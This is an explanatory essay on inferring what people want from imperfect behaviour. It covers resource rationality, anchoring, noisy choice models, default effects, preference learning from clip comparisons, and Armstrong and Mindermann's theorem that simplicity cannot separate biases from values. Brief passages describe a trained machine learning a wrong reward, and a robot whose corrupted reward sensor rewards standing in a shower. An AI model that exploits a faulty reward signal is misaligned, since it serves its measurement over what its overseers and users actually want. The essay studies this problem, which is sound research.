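H is the set of strategies that the brain can carry out, u is the value of the result, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The cost is the value of what the person could otherwise have done with the same time and mental effort. In 1961, the economist George Stigler counted the cost of gathering information, such as the time spent visiting several shops. Lieder and Griffiths also count the cost of thinking about the information. Imagining every situation in which she might use a product takes a shopper far more mental effort than just comparing prices.

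Suppose equally good bottles of wine cost anything from £5 to £15, with every price equally likely, and the caller can keep looking for as long as he likes. He is in a hurry and would pay up to 80p to avoid looking at another bottle. If the best price he has seen is £p, looking at one more bottle will save him £(p − 5)²/20 on average. This is more than 80p only if p is above 9, so he should take the first bottle that costs £9 or less. On an evening when he would pay only 20p to avoid another look, he should hold out for a bottle that costs £7 or less.

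If he held out for £7 while he was in a hurry, he would pay about £1 less for the wine on average but use an extra £2 worth of time. Taking the first acceptable bottle can therefore be the best strategy, as long as he adjusts his standard when his circumstances change. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing of this kind is optimal for certain problems in which information is costly.

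The caller doesn't have to do the calculation himself. If he did, he would also have to work out how long to spend on it, and then how long to spend working that out. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and experience have already found good strategies for most of our decisions. Because these processes are imperfect too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's strategies to be exactly optimal.

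A resource-rational analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the person is solving and its ideal solution.
2. Specify which mental operations she can use, what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the strategy that makes the best trade-off between cost and accuracy.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the description of the problem or of the mind's limits and try again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

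Allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes helps an observer distinguish between what people don't want and what they can't do. On the website Edge, Griffiths imagines a superintelligent system trying to work out what humans want. We haven't found a cure for cancer, but the system would be wrong to conclude that we don't want one. He compares the system's task to working out what his small children want from their very strange behaviour.

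### Explanation or just-so story?

Critics had already complained that it is too easy to make behaviour look rational in this way. In 2011, the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised *Bayesian* models, which explain thinking as ideal reasoning about probabilities. They argued that many of these models have too few constraints, because modellers ignore how the mind works and seldom measure the environment it supposedly adapted to. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such models "just-so stories", because a modeller can adjust the assumptions about people's prior beliefs or values until the ideal answer matches what people did. They added that modellers rarely check whether a simpler explanation without ideal reasoning would fit equally well.

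Griffiths and three co-authors replied in 2012 that the critics had confused a general framework with the particular models built within it. Experiments can show that a model's predictions are wrong, but they can't refute the framework, just as they can't refute a programming language. They also denied that using such models requires believing that people reason perfectly.

Explaining apparent errors by the cost of thinking works only if researchers will give up a model when its predictions fail, because the added cost gives them something new to adjust. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) ask which limits a modeller should assume and when, and they allow different models to include different limits. Lieder and Griffiths list possible costs such as the price of information, the time it takes, and the effort of paying attention or overriding a habit. They also allow an analysis to stop while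 people still behave quite differently from the model, provided that the modeller has described the limits as accurately as the evidence permits. They present resource rationality as a method for finding models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

An observer who infers the caller's search cost from his purchase will never find a mistake, because for every price up to £15 there is a cost that would make buying optimal. If he had taken a bottle at £14, for example, she could call the purchase optimal by saying that each further look would have cost him at least £4.05.

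She could instead measure the cost separately by finding out, on another evening when he is just as rushed, how much he would pay a shop assistant to check each extra bottle for him. If he would pay no more than 20p, she should predict that he will turn down a bottle at £9, and if he buys it, the explanation has failed. To explain behaviour and not just preserve the assumption of rationality, the observer has to measure the cost or limit independently and then use it to predict something new.

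### Stopping an adjustment early

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started with. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number where the wheel stopped, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, which acts as an *anchor*, and don't adjust far enough.

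Lieder argues that it can be rational to stop adjusting an estimate early. In his model, people improve an estimate through a series of small, partly random changes, each of which takes time. They make the number of changes that minimises the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time spent.

For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest may start from 100°C and adjust downwards. Suppose the answer is 68°C and each step, on average, halves the remaining error. The successive estimates are then 84, 76, 72 and 70. If the effort of a step is as bad for them as 3 degrees of error, they should stop at 72, because the third step removes 4 degrees of error but the fourth would remove only 2. If it is as bad as 6 degrees, they should stop at 76. Both estimates are too high, but each is the best trade-off between effort and error.

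In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested whether people adjust their initial guesses less when time is more valuable and more when accuracy matters more. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable and the time he reached the stop. For each bus route, they saw ten earlier departure times, made five practice predictions, and then made 20 predictions.

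Each prediction started with 100 points, worth one US cent in total. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. Every participant faced all four combinations of these penalties, in random order.

The researchers estimated that participants started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way from there to the true delay. The table shows how far they moved in each condition.

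| | No cost for errors | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Suppose the bus was 27.5 minutes late and the starting point was the same in every condition. The average prediction would be about 19 minutes when people lost points only for errors, and about 11 minutes when they lost points only for time. The other two conditions fall in between, as the theory predicts.

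This result passes the test better than most, because the experimenters set the costs and couldn't change them to fit people's answers. However, part of the shortfall would have occurred even if people weren't saving effort, because the computer drew each delay at random. Even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too little for the longest delays and too much for the shortest. But that was true in all four conditions, so it doesn't explain why people adjusted further when errors cost more.

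The theory predicts the amount of adjustment less well from the points alone. When participants lost points for time but not for errors, anyone who cared only about points should have clicked anywhere immediately. Participants still moved 19.6% of the way to the right answer. They may have wanted to be accurate for its own sake, or known enough to make a reasonable guess at once. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two levels of each penalty, so people may adjust their effort gradually, as the theory predicts, or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

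In the first experiment, the researchers also had to infer the starting point from people's answers. In a second, they supplied it by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time. Predictions averaged 12.1 minutes when that time was late and 10.0 when it was early. Charging for time again reduced the adjustment, from 37.2% to 28.2%.

The time and effort that thinking takes can explain why people stop adjusting their estimates too soon, but not why they start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder suggests also changing the beliefs the model attributes to people. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 probably has a reason for choosing 65, so it is sensible to treat the number as a hint. But Tversky and Kahneman's participants had watched the wheel spin, so they would have been applying a habit from conversation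 where it no longer made sense.

### When people think for too long

The theory has failed in experiments where people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. Participants work at their own pace and earn points for correct answers. In the usual model, they add up the evidence for each direction and answer when the difference reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers more accurate but slower.

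The most accurate strategy may not earn the most points. Suppose there is a two-second gap between questions and each correct answer earns one point. Someone who takes one second to answer and is right 80% of the time earns 16 points a minute. Someone who takes two seconds and is right 90% of the time earns only 13.5. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out what threshold of evidence people should reach before answering to earn points fastest. Lieder and Griffiths report that researchers compared people with this ideal and found that they gathered too much evidence.

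A dislike of mental effort can't explain this, because it would lead participants to answer even faster. An observer could say that they hate being wrong, apart from the points they lose. That explanation gives them a different goal, and it needs the same kind of test as the caller's hurry. She would have to estimate how much each participant minds errors in one version of the task, then predict how long he will take when the gap between questions is longer or a correct answer earns more. If she infers how much he minds errors only from how slowly he answers, she can make any speed slower than the ideal look rational.

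## When does the assumption misread what people believe and want?

If an observer won't accept that a person made a mistake, she has to explain what he did by his beliefs or desires. She may then credit him with a belief or desire he doesn't have. Her predictions can still be right, as they were with the caller's wine, but her account will mislead anyone who uses it to judge or help him.

### Wrong change

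In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from 1981, Stich (2011) imagines buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little in change. The boy's action would be rational if he believed that a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or if he were trying to cheat. But Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head.

Suppose the boy knows the price, how much money he received and what each coin is worth, and wants to give the right change. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from his beliefs, a requirement Fodor and Lepore call the *closure principle*. The right amount follows from what the boy knows, so if he were ideally rational, he would have handed over two more cents. The observer must either deny that he has all these beliefs and this desire or accept that he got the sum wrong.

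Watching more sales would help her decide. If the boy is cheating, his errors should nearly always be in his own favour. If he is wrong about what a quarter is worth, he should be happy to swap one for 23 pennies. If he is bad at sums, he should sometimes hand over too much, and he should do better with a pencil and paper.

In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett says that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person didn't hear, didn't see or had other priorities, and only then question his rationality. In extreme cases, we stop treating him as a rational agent and predict what he will do from patterns in his past responses, as Dennett thinks we occasionally do with the insane. Stich replies that this is simply wrong about familiar mistakes, because when someone fails one of the psychologists' card problems, we don't suspect that he wanted to fail.

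We also need to distinguish one mistake from another. Stich describes an astronaut who has sent his craft into a dangerous spin by setting the controls wrongly. He may have slipped in a calculation that he had to do by hand because the computer was down, or he may have forgotten to allow for a nearby asteroid that he could see through the window. Both explanations are easy to understand, and which of them is true affects how much we blame him. Someone who can describe only ideally rational agents can't give either explanation.

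### Which mistakes do we accept?

Two more of Stich's characters show that people excuse some mistakes and not others. Oscar is a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble, but nobody knew of the entailment until a professor proved a new theorem six months after the accident. An ideally rational agent would have seen the danger, but Oscar has an excellent excuse for missing it.

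Otto has a simpler job, which is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He says that he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this explanation. We would suspect that he was asleep, had never learned the instruction or had a sinister motive.

Stich thinks that here, as with the card problems, we judge other people by the mistakes we can imagine making ourselves. We can imagine missing what Oscar missed but not doing what Otto says he did, so in Otto's case we look for a hidden belief or desire.

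This seems right as a description of what people do, but judging others by ourselves can mislead us when we don't know about the mistakes that they make and we don't. Otto may be telling the truth. If people do sometimes see a signal and fail to act on it, a board of inquiry that can't imagine such a lapse will attribute to him a motive he never had. A customer who has always found arithmetic easy may likewise conclude that the boy at the lemonade stand is cheating when he has only made a mistake.

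### Dennett's reply

Stich finds two defences in Dennett's writings. The *hard line* keeps the ideal and plays down the difference between ideal agents and people. The *soft line* lets the observer use a less than ideal agent, with a specified weakness in memory or reasoning, and find out by experiment which weaknesses fit a particular person. Dennett used both in his reply to Stich. He argued that people count as believers because they come close to the ideal, much as one of his noisy pictures still shows five bars, and that some of what looks like irrationality meets a less demanding standard, such as Simon's satisficing.

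The hard line has some merit in the case of the lemonade stand. The boy would say he believes he gave the right change, but he also believes things that imply he didn't. There may be no exact answer to what he believes about the sum, just as there is no exact answer to whether a badly blurred picture still shows a bar. But the customer wants to know whether the boy is honest, and the hard line doesn't help him with that.

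Treating errors as random also throws away information when they follow a rule. Suppose the boy's sister runs the stand the next day, and in each column she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, even when the smaller digit is on top. When a customer pays 50 cents for something that costs 21, she hands back 31 cents instead of 29. If the next customer pays 50 cents for something that costs 32, we can predict that she will hand back 22 cents. If we assumed she was rational, we would predict 18, and adding random errors to 18 would not single out 22.

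Dennett accepts that people make such predictions, and gives the example of someone who tells a chess player that her opponent will forget about her knight once she moves the queen. But he regards these as loose generalisations about human weakness, and says that with rigorous support they would become predictions from the design stance or the physical stance. That is hard to accept for the lemonade stand. To predict that the girl will hand back 22 cents, we need to know how she subtracts, that she has read the price correctly, and that she wants to give the right change. If she wanted to cheat, the same faulty subtraction would lead her to hand back less than 22 cents. So we are still using her beliefs and desires, together with a description of how she reasons from them.

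He also doubted that a theory of belief could build in a fixed amount of error. He compared this to a new rule of chess that counts a game as legal if it contains no more than some number of illegal moves. The comparison is a good objection to a theory that merely tolerates errors, but an observer needs to know which errors a person tends to make and when. Someone who knows that a beginner often moves his knight one square too far can predict his illegal moves without calling them legal.

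In a later paper Dennett came closer to this position. He granted that people learn a great deal from experience about what others believe and want, but insisted that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". Stich prefers this to the hard line and says it resembles his own view. He still objects to the framework, because in most cases nobody knows what it would mean to say that someone *ought* to have a particular belief. It is unclear, for example, whether Nixon ought to have believed that he would not be impeached, or whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to the right or only that there is food there.

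The ideal is more useful in arithmetic than these questions suggest, because we need to know the right amount of change before we can say that the boy gave too little. The soft line is therefore the better defence for the lemonade stand, since it lets us accept Stich's explanation of the mistake and still treat the mistake as a departure from the ideal. It helps much less with Nixon, and even less with what people want, where the right answer is often unclear.

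### What does a lapse show about someone's wants?

According to Dennett's method, people want what they ought to want. Fodor and Lepore call a version of this the *probity principle*, on which agents mostly desire what it would be good for them to have. Stich describes two people who seem not to fit. Brown collects spiders, though they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them pretty. He spends his holiday looking for one in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes the heat. It is hard to say that he ought to want that spider, but he plainly does. Smith stares at a chocolate bar at the checkout, then buys it and eats it, although he knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives.

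An observer who relied on the probity principle would have trouble interpreting either man. An economist who relied on revealed preference could easily interpret Brown, whose plans are consistent, but would conclude that Smith likes one chocolate bar more than he dislikes a week of hives. That might be true, or he may have given in to a craving and would have been grateful if the shop had sold out.

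Noisy rationality might seem to allow for this, since it lets people choose the worse option some of the time. For a choice between cake and fruit, the formula is

P(cake) = e^(β × value of cake) / (e^(β × value of cake) + e^(β × value of fruit))

We used this rule to predict the alien's steps through the maze, where β measured how reliably the alien took the better action. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). Doubling every value and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can set β to 1, which fixes the unit of value. A person then picks the better of two options 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more.

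Suppose a woman takes cake over fruit on 7 lunchtimes out of 10. Turning the formula round gives

value of cake − value of fruit = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The model puts her three portions of fruit down to random error and concludes that she likes cake better.

Now suppose that each morning she pays the canteen 50p not to offer her any cake. If cake is worth 0.85 units more to her than fruit, having it on offer improves her lunch by 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.59 units, on average, so she should refuse to have it removed even for free. If fruit is worth more to her, paying makes sense, because she would otherwise sometimes take cake by mistake. But then the formula predicts that she would take cake less than half the time. No pair of values explains both her choices at lunch and her payment in the morning.

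The two are consistent if we add a temptation that works only when the cake is in front of her. Suppose that when she has to order lunch at breakfast, she picks fruit 8 times in 10. Her breakfast choices then imply that fruit is worth ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 units, more than cake. At lunch she acts as if cake were worth 0.85 units more than fruit. The temptation must therefore add about 2.23 units to the value of cake.

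This calculation can infer both her wants and her bias only because we assumed that she is unbiased at breakfast. We could have assumed instead that she enjoys cake and is too strict with herself in the morning. The same numbers would then give a bias of 2.23 units against cake at breakfast and none at lunch. Her payment of 50p doesn't show which assumption is right, because someone who is too strict would also pay it. We made a *normative assumption* when we took her breakfast choices to show what she really wants. Such an assumption is about what counts as wanting or erring, and behaviour alone can't supply it.

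### Why more data doesn't correct a bias

After only ten lunches, the observer should be quite unsure of her estimate. Seven cakes out of ten is compatible with a difference in value of anything from about −0.5 to 2.2 units, so the woman might still prefer fruit. After 1,000 lunches with 700 cakes, the range narrows to between about 0.71 and 0.98. But if the woman's breakfast choices show what she really wants, the true figure is −1.39, and the extra data have made the observer almost certain of a wrong answer.

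More data removes the effect of chance because the formula already allows for random slips. If cake is worth 0.85 units more than fruit to someone, she will take fruit about 30% of the time, and the more lunches we see, the closer the proportion comes to 30%. More data doesn't remove the effect of temptation, because temptation adds 2.23 units to the apparent value of cake at every lunch.

The harm a wrong model does depends on what it gets wrong. If we take β to be 1 when it is 2, we double our estimates of every difference in value, but we still put cake and fruit in the right order. A small bias can reverse the order when two options are close in value. Suppose β is 1 and someone values fruit 0.1 units more than cake, but is drawn by 0.2 units towards whatever is at the front of the counter. If the cake is at the front, she will take it 52.5% of the time, and we would wrongly conclude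 that she prefers cake. The same bias would hardly matter if she valued fruit 2 units more.

A wrong β can also mislead us when people choose more carefully in some situations than in others. Suppose a man chooses cake over fruit 7 times in 10 when he is rushed, with a β of 0.5, and coffee over tea 8 times in 10 when he has plenty of time, with a β of 2. The real differences in value are 1.69 units for the food and 0.69 for the drink. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout gets 0.85 and 1.39. She correctly infers that he prefers cake and coffee, but wrongly concludes that the drink matters more to him, so she would give up his cake to get him his coffee when he would rather keep the cake.

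### Doing nothing

An employer can't avoid workers' bias towards inaction. When a firm offers new workers a pension, it has to decide whether to enrol them unless they opt out or only if they opt in, and that rule settles what happens to those who never return the form.

Suppose a firm tries both rules on two groups of 100 new workers who are alike in every other way. 80 workers end up in the pension under automatic enrolment and 40 under the other rule. An observer who treats every outcome as a noisy choice would conclude that the first group values the pension 1.39 units more than the extra take-home pay and the second group values it 0.41 units less. Since the groups are alike, these estimates can't both be right about what such workers want after thinking it over.

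The simplest reading is that 40 of every 100 workers will act to join the pension, 20 will act to leave it, and the other 40 will accept whatever the firm has arranged. If those who act are doing what they want, we know what 60 workers want. We can't tell what the other 40 want from their behaviour, because they would accept the arrangement whether they wanted the pension or not. The share of workers who want it could therefore be anything from 40% to 80%.

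A narrower estimate needs an assumption about the people who did nothing.

| Assumption about the workers who did nothing | Share who want the pension |
|---|---|
| None of them wants it | 40% |
| The default pulls everyone equally hard in either direction | 62% |
| They are like the workers who acted | 67% |
| All of them want it | 80% |

The 62% comes from the choice formula. If the pension is worth *d* units more than the pay, and the default adds a pull of *b* units towards itself, then d + b = 1.39 and d − b = −0.41. So *d* is about 0.49 and *b* about 0.90, which means that 62% would join if there were no default. This estimate assumes that the default's pull has nothing to do with what people want. But doing nothing may not have been a mistake for some of the inactive workers, who may have thought about it and found the two options equally good, or may reasonably have trusted the firm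 to choose a sensible default.

### Judging a clip by its score

Engineers face the same difficulty when they train a machine from people's preferences. In one common method, people watch two short clips of behaviour and say which is better. A program finds a reward function that would explain their answers, and the machine then looks for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all recent work of this kind used the choice formula with the total reward earned during each clip as its value:

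P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(total reward of clip 2 − total reward of clip 1))

This leaves out where each clip starts and ends. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends first. In the other, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. The first clip earns more reward, because nothing bad has happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

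They propose that people compare the *regret* of each clip, meaning how much worse the behaviour made things than the best available behaviour would have. When chance plays no part, it is

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

We can put numbers on the car, with −1 for a scrape and −10 for a crash.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best possible from the start | Best possible from the end | Regret |
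|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the usual model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the clip in which the car heads for the wall. The regret model predicts that about one person in 22,000 will.

The wrong model does more damage when engineers use it to infer what people want. Suppose 95% of viewers prefer the clip with the scrape. The usual model then implies that this clip's reward is about 2.94 units higher than the other's. If ordinary driving has a reward of zero, scraping the wall must have a reward of nearly 3. Unless other comparisons correct this estimate, the machine will learn that viewers like cars to scrape walls, when they wanted the driver to avoid a crash.

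Luck causes a similar confusion. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has one chance in 1,000 of paying 1,000, so the buyer loses 1 on average. In one clip, someone buys the winning ticket and gains 998. In another, someone sensibly keeps her money. The usual model predicts that people will strongly prefer the first clip. When chance matters, Knox and colleagues measure regret by each action's expected return, so buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses.

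Knox and colleagues tested their regret model on preferences they collected from people who compared clips from a simple grid world. The model predicted these preferences better than the usual one did, and the reward functions it inferred led to policies that suited people better. But the task involved no chance, so the results can't show whether people would prefer a good decision to a lucky one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

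Their model still assumes that people are rational enough to recognise the best behaviour when they see it. They acknowledge that this will be less true where people lack expertise. A beginner at chess who watches a player give up her queen to force a win may think the move a blunder and prefer a clip in which she keeps the queen. Someone using the regret model would assume that the beginner had judged correctly, and would infer that he cares more about queens than about winning.

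### When mistakes make wants easier to see

Errors aren't always an obstacle to working out what people want. Suppose a man always chooses cake over fruit, and fruit over nothing. We know the order of his preferences but not their strength, so we can't tell whether he should take fruit for certain or a coin toss between cake and nothing.

If a woman makes random errors, we can infer how strongly she prefers one option to another from how often she picks the worse one, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose she picks cake over fruit 7 times in 10 and fruit over nothing 9 times in 10. The formula then puts fruit 2.20 units above nothing and cake 3.04 units above nothing. The coin toss between cake and nothing is worth half of 3.04, or 1.52, so she should take the fruit. If she had picked fruit over nothing only 6 times in 10, fruit would be worth 0.41 and cake 1.25.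 The toss would then be worth 0.63, and she should take it.

In a related result, Knox and colleagues proved that if people never make random errors and compare clips only by total reward, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to find a reward function that leads to the right policy. The same failure can occur, with or without random error, when clips show only a single step, or when the possible courses of action differ in length. If people compare regret instead, unlimited comparisons are always enough. In the coin toss example, someone who judges by regret compares *choosing* the toss with *choosing* the fruit, so we can learn directly from her answer which choice is better for her.

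A known bias can also help us infer what people want. Suppose workers are enrolled in a pension by default, and we know they will fill in the form to opt out only if leaving is worth at least an hour of their time. When a worker opts out, we can infer that she values leaving at least that much. If she found forms no trouble, we could infer only that she had some preference for leaving. We learn less from a worker who stays in, since she may still want to leave, but not enough to spend an hour on it.

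These inferences all depend on having the right model of people's mistakes. If we assume the form takes an hour when it takes ten minutes, we will overestimate how strongly the workers who opted out object to the pension. We can infer how much the woman likes fruit from her slips only if she makes fewer of them as the stakes rise. If she presses the wrong button on one lunch order in ten, whatever is on offer, she will choose nothing over fruit one time in ten however much she likes fruit.

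## Can complete data and a preference for simplicity reveal a person's irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even perfect data and a preference for simple explanations may not be enough to correct an observer's wrong model of a man's mistakes. They suppose that the observer knows the man's whole policy, which is what he would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. She also knows how the world responds to each of his actions. Watching him for longer can't teach her anything more, so her remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

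Every pair she considers fits the policy exactly, so she doesn't have to trade accuracy against length, as she would with approximate models and limited data. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some useless pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. They also argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would consider sensible is longer.

### Five explanations of the same behaviour

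Suppose a man only ever faces two situations. At his desk he can work or scroll on his phone, and he scrolls. At lunch he can have fruit or cake, and he has cake. At least five planner-reward pairs produce exactly this policy.

| Pair | Planner | Scroll | Work | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | ignore the rewards, scroll and eat cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | take the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
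| Greedy, with both halves negated | take the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensible | add 1 to scrolling and cake, then take the highest | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sensible, with both halves negated | subtract 1 from scrolling and cake, then take the lowest | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The indifferent pair and the two greedy pairs are *degenerate*, meaning that each puts all the information about the man into one half of the pair. In the indifferent pair, the planner is a copy of his policy and he wants nothing. In the greedy pair, he wants to do whatever he does and always succeeds. In the negated greedy pair, he hates whatever he does and always picks the worst option.

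The sensible pair is the explanation most people would give. The man would be better off working and eating fruit, but temptation adds 1 to the appeal of scrolling and cake. Scrolling then seems worth 1.2 to him and work 0.8, so he scrolls. If we negate both halves, he would rather scroll and eat cake, but he tries to do whatever is worst for him. A bias makes scrolling seem worse than working (−1.2 against −0.8), so his two faults cancel out and he scrolls, as he wanted.

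These differences matter to anyone who wants to help him. A helper who accepted the greedy pair would keep his phone charged and bring him cake, while one who accepted the sensible pair would block his phone at work and order fruit. The negated greedy pair leads to the same help as the sensible pair, but only because he has two options in each situation. If he could also pour coffee over his keyboard, the negated greedy pair would assign that a reward of 0, the same as working.

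Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

We can see how little the policy shows by counting planners. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the four actions give 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four possible policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the policy we observe. An observer who initially thought every planner equally likely would therefore learn nothing about what the man wants, even from his complete policy.

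This differs from two ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what is best, so the observer doesn't need to know the scale. If she sees a perfectly rational agent in only one environment, many reward functions may explain its behaviour, but she can narrow them down by watching it in others. Neither point helps with the man at his desk, because his whole policy covers every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare his case to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

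### How much can a wrong guess cost?

A helper who doesn't know what the man wants could look for a plan that does reasonably well whatever he wants. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well this can work. In the paper's example, a robot's reward sensor may be faulty. The sensor gives the maximum reading when the robot stands in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited it. But if any fault is possible, the shower reading might be right and the reading for baking cakes might be wrong, and the robot has no way to tell.

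As with the clips of driving, regret is the shortfall from the best possible total reward. If R is the true reward function and π the plan, then

largest regret of π over all R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any plan over all R

For example, suppose the helper divides ten hours of the man's time between work and scrolling. One reward function gives 1 for each hour of work and 0 for each hour of scrolling, and another does the opposite. If she plans seven hours of work, her regret is 3 if he wants to work and 7 if he wants to scroll. However she divides the time, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The highest possible regret is 10, when she gives him ten hours of the wrong activity.

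The general proof pairs every reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R. A plan that lasts t steps and earns a total of G under R earns t − G under 1 − R. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals any plan could earn under R, this plan's regret is M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret any plan could have under R, so the larger of the two is at least half of that.

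A later theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result. In its simplest example, an agent doesn't know which of two states is valuable. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever one is valuable.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply Everitt and colleagues' theorem to human behaviour by treating irrationality as the faulty sensor. An unknown planner distorts what the man wants into what he does, just as an unknown fault distorts the true reward into a sensor reading. The machine-learning conference NIPS's page of reviews for the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), quotes a reviewer who thought this part added little to the original theorem and asked for more emphasis on simplicity.

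The reviewer had a point, because the theorem depends on allowing every reward function along with its opposite, and so describes a helper who knows nothing about what people want. Everitt and colleagues found their version unsurprising, since they had assumed no connection between the readings and the truth. If the helper could dismiss the opposite reward function as implausible, the proof would fail. People usually avoid the conclusions of such theorems by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely, so it matters a great deal whether that assumption also works for inferring what people want.

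### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. They don't need to know which fitting pair is the simplest. Whatever it is, a few instructions will turn it into a degenerate one:

1. Apply the simplest pair's planner to its reward function, which produces the man's policy.
2. To get the indifferent pair, build a planner that ignores its input and outputs this policy, then add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
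3. To get the greedy pair, build a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then add the rule "take the highest reward".
4. To get the negated greedy pair, put a minus sign in front of both halves.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and these instructions never take more than 200. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and at least 1,000,000 because no pair that fits is shorter than the simplest one.

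The figure of 200 depends on the computer language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if such conversions never add more than c bits, and leave the reader to judge how small c must be. Most programming languages can express "take the highest reward" as a short loop. But someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair has an enormous description. Armstrong and Mindermann want to exclude such languages, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

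The same reasoning shows that the sensible pair and its negated version differ in length by at most c bits. Either could be shorter. The sensible pair would probably be easier to write in a language built around maximising rewards, while the negated version might be easier in one built around minimising costs.

However, each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, so a pair 200 bits longer than the shortest starts out about 10⁶⁰ times less likely, and nothing the man does can change these odds. The proof therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest description, but not that an observer who prefers simplicity would choose one. The NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the draft, that the number of pairs counted as among the simplest grows exponentially with the constant.

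### Does computing time help?

We might hope to penalise the greedy pair for being slow, because its planner has to check every action to find the highest reward, and each check requires working out what the man's policy would do. If he has 50 possible actions, the planner runs the policy 50 times to make one choice.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that take computing time into account:

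Kt = length of planner + length of reward function + log(running time)

KT = length of planner + length of reward function + running time

The extra runs add only about 6 bits on the first measure, because log₂ 50 is about 5.6, but they could add a great deal on the second. The indifferent pair avoids the penalty on either measure because it runs the policy only once. The greedy pair can avoid it too if its planner can read the reward function's program. When the planner recognises that the program just rewards whatever a certain policy does, it can run that policy once and copy its output. That planners can read programs is an extra assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

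They also considered limiting how the complexity is divided between the two halves. Limiting the length of just one half doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one half that is already as simple as possible. Requiring the two halves to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then mix them. She could say that the man scrolls at his desk whatever the rewards are, but takes the highest reward at lunch, where cake is worth 1. By dividing up his situations this way, she could get any balance between the halves without explaining him any better.

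### What remains a conjecture

None of these proofs compares a degenerate pair with the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length, and they support this with three informal arguments. A proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", and they think finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

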